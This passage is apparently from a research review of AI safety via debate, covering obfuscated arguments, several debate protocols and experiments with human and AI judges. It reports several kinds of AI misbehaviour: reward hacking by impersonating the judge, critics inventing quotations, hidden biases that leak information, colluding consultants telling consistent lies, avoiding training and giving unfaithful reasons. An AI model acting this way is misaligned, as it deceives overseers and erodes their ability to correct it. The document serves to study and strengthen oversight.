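Cross-examination prevents the switch by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater, which the system saves each time the debater makes a statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning. The honest debater undercuts if the copy answers "only the ice", undermines if it answers "the ice and the air", and quotes two conflicting answers if its answers vary.

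Developers can copy an AI system but not a person, so the human debaters had to approximate cross-examination. When an answer surprised the opponent, they could replay the debate from the earlier round with the meaning fixed. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples. In theory, it extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose supporting evidence would be exponentially long. A simpler commitment had already helped in Irving and colleagues' test, in which two programs revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. The honest program won 89 percent of games when its opponent had to name a false digit in advance, and 74 percent when it didn't.

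An overseer can use premise links to see which steps use a claim, but not whether a word in the claim keeps the same meaning in each step. Cross-examination can test that, but it can't expose a flaw that neither debater knows how to find.

### When nobody can find the bad step

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each 99 percent likely to be right, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the argument probably contains a mistake. But Bob can say of any one step only that it has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and a judge who checks a step at random will nearly always find it sound.

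A dishonest debater can make the situation worse by arranging for exactly one step to be wrong. Barnes and Christiano show how in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these is false, but it could be either. She then supports each of them the same way, with new statements that are equally uncertain. This gives four claims, of which exactly one is false. After seven levels there are 128 claims, each more than 99 percent likely to be true, although the argument as a whole is certain to fail.

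Barnes and Christiano call such an argument obfuscated. Both debaters may know that its conclusion is wrong, but neither can feasibly find the step that fails. Bob therefore cannot undermine the argument, because he has no specific premise to deny, or undercut it, because he has no specific inference to attack. He can still rebut it by arguing for the opposite conclusion.

When Bob rebuts Alice's argument with one of his own, the judge may have no reason to prefer his. In Barnes and Christiano's illustration, the debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge, is prime. Bob uses a standard test to show that it isn't, without finding its factors, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. Alice picks a number X and asserts that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but if he could always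 tell which, he could factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Alice can likewise reply that her argument is good, so some step in his proof must be wrong, though she can't say which.

Barnes and Christiano think Bob could probably win this debate by explaining that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They worry more about questions on which the honest debater relies on experience. A physicist who has seen many similar problems may sense that an approach is going wrong, but a lay judge cannot assess that feeling. If the physicist replaces it with explicit steps, the honest argument becomes long too. Two of the team's honest arguments had reached about 30 claims each when less than half of each was written out. In these debates, the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident about a final claim to favour the honest side.

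No simple policy solves the judge's problem. If Bob loses whenever he fails to locate a flaw, obfuscated arguments win. If he only has to say that there must be a flaw somewhere, every long argument loses, including correct ones. ASPIC+ would not help Bob either, because it bans rebutting strict conclusions, so he would have to name a premise. Prakken's proposed exception to the ban suits this case better, although Bob would still have to show that his argument is at least as strong.

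The evidence that people can build such arguments comes from the team's own physics debates, and nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The theoretical limit is clearer. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters have realistic computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is far smaller than PSPACE. Conclusions in MA have a proof short enough for a debater to write down in full and for a judge to check using random choices.

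### Writing out the whole argument

The protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) accepts this limit. Alice has to write out every step, so Bob never has to guess which branch of an unwritten argument contains the flaw. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out a version for computations that consult uncertain human judgements:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on.
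2. Alice and Bob jointly draw a random number, each getting part of it from a separate copy of the other. This number and Alice's probability together fix the bit.
3. Bob either lets the computation continue or stops it and says that the probability is wrong.
4. If Bob stops it, the judge samples that one step repeatedly, and Alice loses if her probability was too far off. If he never does, the last bit is the answer.

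The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater and the judge both do a limited amount of work. Bob can check each step as it appears, and the judge examines at most one. The debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even if it can use only efficient strategies. (The proof is generous with the judge's time. The number of samples depends on K, which measures how sensitive the answer is to errors in the probabilities. With K = 1, the judge would sample the disputed step about 20 million times.)

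The drawback is that the argument can become very long. For a change to a program, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that Alice would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that a computation may be short in the form an AI system uses but far too long to produce in a form that people can judge. The debaters could then explore only part of the argument, which would bring back the obfuscation problem.

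### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate still narrows the dispute, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks the current claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely they are to be true, including how the truth of each is correlated with the truth of the others. Alice then chooses which subclaim to debate next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains points if Bob's probabilities are inconsistent from one round to the next in the direction she predicted, and loses points if she has the direction wrong. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

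The argument with 100 steps and one hidden error shows why this helps. Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He then gives every step a 99 percent chance of being true and the conclusion no chance, and these estimates are consistent. If Alice doesn't know where the error is, she will almost always pick a true step, where Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. She gains very little because her reward is proportional to his error.

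The same answer would let a dishonest Bob resist a correct argument. If all 100 steps are true, he can still claim that one of them is false, and an honest Alice can again catch him out by only one percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest Alice wins only if her argument is stable. A breakdown into subclaims is ρ-stable if it meets this condition for every ε:

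If each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with a probability of at most ρε.

For an argument that needs all of its 100 steps, ρ is 100. With an error rate of 1 percent on each step, the conclusion can be wrong every time, because exactly one step may fail each time. If a claim instead needs the support of most published studies and two thirds support it, ρ is 4, and an error rate of 1 percent on each study can make the conclusion wrong at most 4 percent of the time. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice gains more when a dishonest Bob finally contradicts himself or the judge than she lost earlier.

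Stability affects usefulness more than safety, because instability can make a true argument fail but cannot make a false one succeed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable to distrust an argument that depends on many uncertain judgements all being exactly right. They suggest that Alice could support a program with enough tests that no single one is decisive. For mathematics, where every step must hold, they suggest proofs that a computer can check.

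The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the protocol can still give a wrong verdict on a particular one. The amount of computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so Alice would have to present 100 steps over several rounds. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him needs the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and the researchers have since corrected it.

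### Objecting that an argument is too fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with a simpler choice. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion depends too delicately on the subclaims, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities set by a formula, and the debate continues from there.

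Suppose a claim is true if most papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice says that 50 of 99 do. One bad paper among the 50 would overturn her conclusion, so Bob objects that it is too fragile. His objection is an undercut because it denies that so narrow a majority is enough, without disputing any of the papers. If Alice instead says that two thirds of the papers support the claim, and her conclusion is false, at least a quarter of those supporting papers must be bad. Bob can then pick one of the supporting papers at random and have at least a one in four chance of finding an error, even though he doesn't know where the errors are.

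The chance of catching a false claim in one debate is at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds and ρ is the same measure of sensitivity as before. Suppose a debate has three rounds, each round splits a claim into 99 subclaims, and ρ = 4. A full check would have to cover 970,299 final claims. One debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, and repeating the debate about 190 times raises that chance to 95 percent.

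Repeated evidence does less harm here than in a QBAF, where two versions of the same argument can count twice. If all the supporting papers share a flaw, Bob can expose it by picking any one of them, provided that the judge can recognise the flaw.

Li and colleagues' guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate and hold for each question, not just on average. Bob can also use the same strategy against every Alice, whereas the earlier proof needs a different strategy for each way Alice might lie. But the new protocol covers the same class of problems, and Li and colleagues proved that no other protocol can do much better if its only access to human judgement is through questions to the judge. On a problem with sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ questions.

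Repeated halving therefore doesn't help with long arguments that need every step. Splitting 128 steps over seven rounds gives ρ = 2 in each round, but the product across the rounds is still 2⁷ = 128. A protocol would have to use something else to do better, and Li and colleagues mention Bob's own ability to solve the problem as one possibility. Without such a protocol, an AI system can get a conclusion accepted through debate only if it finds an argument that still holds when a few steps are wrong, and some true conclusions may not have one.

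### Correct arguments with another purpose

A protocol that produces correct answers may still let a debater influence the judge in other ways. In September 2026, Holland and colleagues studied debaters who win with acceptable arguments but choose among them to serve a hidden aim. For example, an AI system defending a good software design could always pick the true reasons that make one supplier look bad.

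One mathematical model uses doubly-efficient debate. Alice, one of the debaters, loses a challenge only if a probability is off by more than a set margin, so she can bias her estimates slightly up or down without losing. If the direction of the bias depends on some fact unrelated to the question, the record of the debate gradually reveals that fact to the judge. The amount revealed in each round can be tiny, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. These small biases don't affect who wins.

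None of the three attacks deals with this, because the conclusion is right and each step is within the rules. Bob also has no reason to complain if complaining won't win him the debate. Holland and colleagues propose letting him challenge a consistent bias across several rounds as well as an error in a single round. This check narrows the range of biases that Alice can get away with but gives the judge more work. It addresses only the kind of disclosure they modelled, and their result doesn't show how much a real judge would be influenced.

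### Whether training would find honest play

A proof that honesty wins doesn't mean that AI systems will learn to be honest. In November 2026, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues pointed out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that most earlier theory treats the judge's standards as known. In their model, the debaters don't know at first which arguments prove an answer correct. They have to learn this from the judge's verdicts, without ever seeing the correct answers.

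Lechner and colleagues constructed problems that opposing debaters can never learn to solve, but that cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes. A debater trying to win has no reason to make the argument that would teach both sides the most. Cooperation isn't safer in general, though. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both agents for honesty but worried that the agents would agree on a consistent set of lies.

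A judge's mistakes can also lead the learner to make many more. For any number d above 1, Lechner and colleagues found problems on which the best learner makes at most d mistakes if every verdict is right, but at least on the order of dk mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees labels directly, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes in the long run. A low rate of judging errors therefore doesn't by itself guarantee a low error rate in the trained system, although the researchers designed these problems as worst cases, and they don't show that debate training usually amplifies errors this much.

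### What a safety case would still need

In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sketched how a developer might use debate in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The system would do AI research in an offline data centre that the developer resets after each project. The developer would have to defend four claims: training has brought both debaters close to their best play, debaters at that level rarely give wrong answers, the error rate won't rise during deployment, and the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

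The sketch lists what these claims depend on:

| Requirement | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Training explores every strategy that would earn a high reward | A model could avoid using good counterarguments so that training doesn't reinforce them |
| The protocol defeats obfuscated arguments | A debater could win with a false claim that nobody can refute |
| Arguments are stable | The protocol could reject correct answers |
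| Human judgements have little consistent bias | Training could reward answers that people wrongly believe |
| The stakes are low and training continues during deployment | A few errors could cause serious harm before anyone corrects them |

UK AISI said that it didn't know how to guarantee thorough exploration and that the overall argument was not strong with the available techniques. Li and colleagues' protocol has since strengthened the case against obfuscated arguments, but their lower bound makes the stability requirement harder to avoid. Nobody has established how many of the important questions in AI research have stable arguments.

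According to the sketch, prover-estimator debate also shares a weakness with the early physics debates. Alice could change a word's definition from one subclaim to the next, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim wouldn't notice. Cross-examination was designed for this problem, but combining it with prover-estimator debate remains an open task.

Human judgement may be the hardest requirement to meet. UK AISI expects random errors to cancel out during training, so it focuses on mistakes that judges make consistently. It proposes measuring these in trial debates on questions with known answers, and perhaps letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. Without such protection, a debater could win by narrowing the dispute to a small, clear question that judges consistently get wrong.

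## What debate experiments found about judges

The protocols above narrow a dispute to one small question, but most experiments skip this step. Typically, two AI systems write a few short speeches, and a judge reads them all and picks an answer. These experiments show how people and weaker models react to arguments they can't fully check, but not how well narrowing works.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and the judge may question it. In many experiments, a coin toss decides whether the consultant argues for the right answer or the wrong one. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway. The choice of baseline can determine whether debate appears to help. If an AI system is right 75 percent of the time, a judge who believes everything it says will score 75 percent in open consultancy but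 only 50 percent when a coin toss assigns the side. A debate protocol that brings the same judge to 65 percent would therefore do better than consultancy with assigned sides but worse than open consultancy.

### Debates about a hidden text

Debate's early successes were in reading comprehension. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see. Human judges did better than AI judges under every protocol. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a similar arrangement, in which the judge saw only the passages the debaters quoted. The transcript marked quotations that really came from the story. This protects the judge from invented evidence, but the judge still has to decide whether a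 genuine passage supports the answer.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues reported in 2023 that debate beat consultancy when the judge could not see the story. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that many judges in that study went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias* that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, whereas Julian Michael reports in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning.

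Debate's advantage shrank once judges could see all the information. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested AI judges on a wide range of tasks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in those tests, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when no information was hidden from the judge. The early gains therefore came largely from bringing evidence to the judge's attention. That would help an overseer who has no time to read a long test log, but it might do little for one who has read the log and can't tell what it means.

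### People and AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues tested both kinds of judge in October 2026, without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, the statements were that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and that it merely funded exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in free text, in three turns of at most 100 words. Each of the 507 people in the study judged a single debate or consultancy, and about half of them started with a false general belief about the topic.

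The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent before and after they read the arguments. The AI judges in it had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Protocol | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People who later discussed the case in groups | Debate | 52.0 | 63.0 |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9 | 96.0 |
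| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4 | 76.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3 | 47.5 |

The 16-point gain in the first row is statistically significant, but these judges started below chance. Tossing a coin after the debate would have raised their accuracy to about 50 percent, so about half of the gain could come from people losing confidence in a false belief. Their final accuracy was still only 58 percent. The second group gained 11 points from a fairer starting point, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

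People's confidence helped predict whether they were right. When people judged debates alone or before a group discussion, they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 in 28 percent of judgments, and 75 percent of those judgments were correct. An overseer could use such ratings to decide which verdicts to accept and which to review.

All the AI judges except the small Gemma model ended up far more accurate than the human judges, probably because their training had already covered the facts, which left debate little to correct. The researchers therefore instructed models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. Debate reinforced whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 had been given, raising its accuracy from 91 to 93 percent with true beliefs and lowering it from 13 to 8 percent with false ones. But it partly corrected Gemini 2.5 Pro's false beliefs, raising its accuracy from 4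 to 20 percent.

Carro and colleagues told the model to answer from an assigned perspective and also to revise it for good reasons, and they acknowledge that these instructions may conflict. Playing a mistaken person is also different from being mistaken. The study is good evidence that debate can correct people and that it can lead a small model to abandon right answers. It is weaker evidence that AI judges in general cannot benefit from debate, and GPT-5.2 did benefit.

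Combining judges helped people more than it helped models. A vote weighted by confidence raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their discussion lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. Seven-judge panels drawn from five different models improved with discussion, from 58 to 64 percent. Copies of one model share its mistakes, so adding more copies does little to protect an overseer from them.

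### When a critic helps a judge check an answer

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) studied a task closer to everyday oversight. One model, the proposer, solves a problem, and a critic reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. The judge sees the problem, the full solution and the free-text speeches, then labels the solution right or wrong. The problems were 976 programming challenges and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one.

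The baseline was open consultancy, so the proposer never had to defend an answer it rejected. Elasky and colleagues measured judges by macro-F1, which averages scores for recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything does badly. The last two columns below show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
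|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. In the first three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. These judges also checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise what the critic said as if it were testimony.

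Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before. A typical useful critique of a program gave an input on which the program would fail. This is a rebuttal that the judge can verify by tracing a single case. That may partly explain why critics helped so much on these tasks, since a flaw in a scientific argument rarely comes with such a simple demonstration.

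The critic's first speech accounted for all of the gain. Removing the later rebuttals left 94 to 99 percent of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up that added mathematics problems, also found no benefit from rebuttals. An overseer could therefore get most of debate's benefit from one independent critique, with much less compute. With only five pairings, the explanation for why debate helped in some and not others remains a hypothesis. The size of the gain also depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt cut the first pairing's gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

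### Training against a judge

Judging is harder when an AI system is trained to win the judge's approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether each final answer was right, and its verdicts were the only reward for correctness. The researchers kept the true answers out of training and used them to measure what the model learned.

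Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues think the stability matters more than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

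The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by taking away its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic learned to invent quotations and claim that the solver had misread the problem. In that setting, letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that rebuttals added nothing, perhaps because their critics were not trained to win.

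Kenton and colleagues also ran a version without a critic in which the model had to write its solution as numbered steps of limited length. Its performance peaked lower than with free text and declined rapidly. The researchers suspect that the format drew effort away from the mathematics. The result suggests that structure can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show whether numbered steps would help in a debate, because there was no critic to refer to the numbers.

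The rules made undercutting especially awkward because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, regardless of the reasoning. Even after a sound undercut, the judge might have to solve the whole problem to reach a verdict. Late in training, critics often pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, and the judge found these objections convincing although they did not show whether the answer was right.

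### Letting the experts settle it

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues tried to spare the judge from choosing between opposing experts. In their protocol, two AI consultants with different answers look for the crux of their disagreement, which can be a disputed premise, an inference or a smaller question. Each consultant reconsiders its answer every turn, for up to five turns, and either keeps it or adopts the other's. The judge then reads the exchange and answers the question.

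The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two consultants was right at first. The judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, saw the same questions as the consultants but answered only about a fifth of them correctly on their own. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
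| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate with fixed sides | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two separate consultancies | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Always following the better consultant | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 percentage points on average, but debate was a weak baseline. One of the two answers was always right, so random guessing would have scored 50 percent. Disagreement resolution's gain over two separate consultancies was only about five points, and with GPT-4o and Claude the consultancies did better. Always following the better consultant would have beaten both, but an overseer would need to know in advance which one that was.

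The gain came mostly from moving the decision from a weak judge to stronger consultants. The consultants agreed on about 98 percent of the questions, so the judge, GPT-4o mini, almost never had to examine an unresolved crux. It accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. In a comparison of judges of different strength, the protocol helped only the weakest tier, while the two stronger tiers did about three points better with debate.

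Jiang and colleagues state that they assume the consultants follow instructions and reason reliably. When both consultants settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, neither was left to warn the judge. Two systems trying to mislead an overseer could do this on purpose. Irving and colleagues raise a similar worry, that agents could tell a consistent set of lies. The protocol may help get better answers from cooperative models, but it offers little protection against dishonest ones.

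### Why the results differ

Debate seems to help judges most when it supplies something they lack but can check or understand, which would help explain why the experiments' results differ. A person who has never heard of a supersonic passenger market can learn about it from a debate, and a judge that can trace a program can check an input said to make it fail. However, large AI judges gained little from arguments about facts they already knew, and GPT-4o mini could not reliably choose between two expert arguments about graduate-level science.

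The comparisons also differed, so a 14-point gain in one study and a 13-point gain in another measure different things. In Carro and colleagues' consultancies, people met a consultant who was wrong half the time, while Elasky and colleagues let the consultant defend its own solution. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which two experts disagreed, so their judges could not simply trust whatever the AI said.

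### Judges who already lean one way

Overseers are rarely neutral when they begin to judge an AI output. Recchia and colleagues studied this problem with 192 people, whom they told that a language model was right most of the time, but not always. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of the constructed language Lojban. They gave a first answer, chatted freely with an early GPT model, and answered again. On its own, the model got three of the four questions right. Half of the participants also read free-text arguments for both answers before the chat.

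| | Accuracy after the chat |
|---|---|
| People who saw no prepared arguments | 69% |
| People who saw arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The four-point difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and neither group beat the model. But people who saw the arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when the model was wrong. The accuracy result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation. Their confidence also matched their accuracy less well. An overseer who mainly fears missing the model's errors might accept that worse calibration, but following the model would have given at least as many right answers overall.

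The conversations suggest how people caught the errors. In 72 cases, a participant ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the chat. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions, combined information from several questions, or did both. A contradiction can give an overseer reason to distrust an answer without showing which premise or inference is wrong.

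In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave participants long answers from GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. One group also received structured guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. People who look for evidence can easily find material that fits what they have just read. The guidance brought no overall advantage, perhaps because it came from the same model whose answers were being checked.

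Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judges with stronger prior beliefs. The 68 judges, selected for their mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19, assessed factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o debaters and consultants cited reference sources in free-text arguments, and the judges could ask questions. Across 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

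Debate did better than consultancy mostly because fewer judges gave up a right answer. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 percent of consultancy sessions, compared with 9 percent of debates. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started out right, the judge was still right at the end only 49 percent of the time. Judges with sceptical views also did better with debate than with consultancy, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

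When given personas that imitated the participants, the study's AI judges reached 78.5 percent accuracy with debate, higher than the participants' own accuracy. This result contradicts a simple reading of the title of Carro and colleagues' paper. They suggest that the two studies may have differed in how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode the models' existing knowledge.

### How style moves a verdict

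Judges can also respond to how an argument is written. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, built 68 debates from four detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both had access to the whole story, while the 369 human judges saw only the debate. Each judge read one debate in free text, organised into an account of the scene, arguments and rebuttals.

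The researchers rewrote one side's arguments, either the culprit's or the innocent suspect's, to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. They used four techniques, and the table gives the average shift towards the rewritten side.

| Technique | What changed | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The debater returned to information introduced early | 9.2 points |
| Fallacies | The debater used faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 points |
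| Jargon | The debater used technical or legal language | 7.2 points |
| Verbosity | The debater wrote more and added a supporting reason | 11.1 points |
| All four together | | 8.6 points |

The combined shift was statistically significant, but none of the separate shifts was. A shift of 8.6 points is measured from the midpoint, so the same side's win rate would be about 17 points higher when the technique favoured it than when the technique favoured its opponent. That difference could easily decide a close debate.

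Only the jargon and fallacy rewrites kept the planned content fixed. Anchoring changed where information appeared, and verbosity added a reason, so judges may have had some grounds for preferring the longer argument. Liu and colleagues also tested each rewritten debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict towards the rewritten side and none changed it the other way. The result therefore shows the effect of manipulations selected for swaying AI judges, and doesn't measure how much ordinary differences in style matter.

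Debaters also had less chance to answer fallacies than they would in practice. The researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged, so when one debater committed a fallacy, the opponent could not point it out in a new speech. An undercut would help here. People who correctly identified the side that used a manipulative style chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. An opponent who named the fault might have had a similar effect, but the experiment could not show that.

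Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. This gap may not be due to speaking order, because the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, and the first two stories may have been easier. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. This suggests that telling judges to focus on physical evidence could help, although the judges who did so may already have been more careful readers.

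### Which attacks the experiments recorded

None of these experiments gave judges an argument graph with separate premises and inferences. The table shows the closest each experiment came to recording what an objection targeted.

| Experiment | What the judge read | Closest record of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Free text about a hidden story | None |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Free text with quotations | Which quotations were genuine |
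| Carro and colleagues | Free text | None |
| Elasky and colleagues | A solution and free-text speeches | Whether the judge checked the critic's claims |
| Kenton and colleagues | A solution and a short critique | A description of the critic's usual tactics |
| Jiang and colleagues | Free text about a crux | The crux, but no results by type of crux |
| Recchia and colleagues | Free-text arguments and a chat | None |
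| Rahman and colleagues | Free text with citations | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Free text in fixed stages | Which speeches contained planted fallacies |

The main results of the debate experiments do not separate attacks on premises, inferences and conclusions. It is therefore unclear whether debate helps judges equally with all three, or succeeds mostly through rebuttals, such as inputs that make a solution fail or facts that contradict an answer. The verdicts do not show the difference either, because judges had to choose between two answers or label a solution right or wrong, and could not withhold judgement.

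Researchers could also record how judges rate each argument, as De Wynter and Yuan (2025) did in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*. Five professional annotators read 51 debates and scored separately whether each argument gave reasons, whether the reasons were relevant, whether they supported the conclusion, and whether the debater had answered counterarguments. Agreement averaged 0.86 for the scores of individual arguments but only 0.41 for who had won, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People may agree much more about the parts of an argument than about the overall result. AI raters agreed with the annotators little better than chance on many of the same criteria. The topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs, had no known answers, so agreement here doesn't mean accuracy.

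Splitting an argument into steps does not guarantee a better verdict either. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues propose a protocol in which a person can question a premise, ask for support for an inference or challenge a conclusion with a counterexample. So far, they have tested a related procedure only with AI models in both roles. Answers that survived questioning were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

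The missing experiment would show some judges a debate as free text and others the same debate with its premises, inferences and attacks marked. Some of the material for this already exists. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) started from debates in which people had labelled every link as support or attack, then removed the links before AI judges read the text. Restoring the links for half of the judges would be easy, but measuring accuracy also requires questions with known answers, which Elasky and colleagues' programming problems have. Using those problems would only require someone to mark which part of the solution each critique attacks.

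## Whether the stated argument is the reason for the answer

Marking the premises and inferences of an argument helps an overseer make specific objections, but those objections may not address what produced the answer, because a model can reach a conclusion for one reason and give a different one in its argument. An overseer can then refute every stated premise without changing how the model will answer next time.

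### Two uses of a stated argument

An overseer can treat a structured output as evidence that the answer is true, or as evidence of how the model decides. An argument is faithful if it reports what determined the output. An unfaithful argument can still support the answer, but it doesn't show how the model decides.

Suppose the coding agent reports that its patch is safe because all tests passed. But it would have recommended merging the patch regardless of the test results, because a message in the project's chat log showed that the team wanted to release that day. The table shows what an overseer can learn from two checks of the argument and two reruns of the agent.

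| What the overseer does | Is the patch safe? | Why did the agent recommend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finds that no test runs the changed function | The argument for safety fails | Still unknown |
| Finds that the tests cover the function and all passed | The argument for safety stands | Still unknown |
| Reruns the agent with a log in which tests fail | No new evidence | The agent still says "merge", so the tests did not decide it |
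| Reruns the agent without the chat message | No new evidence | The agent now says "hold", so the message mattered |

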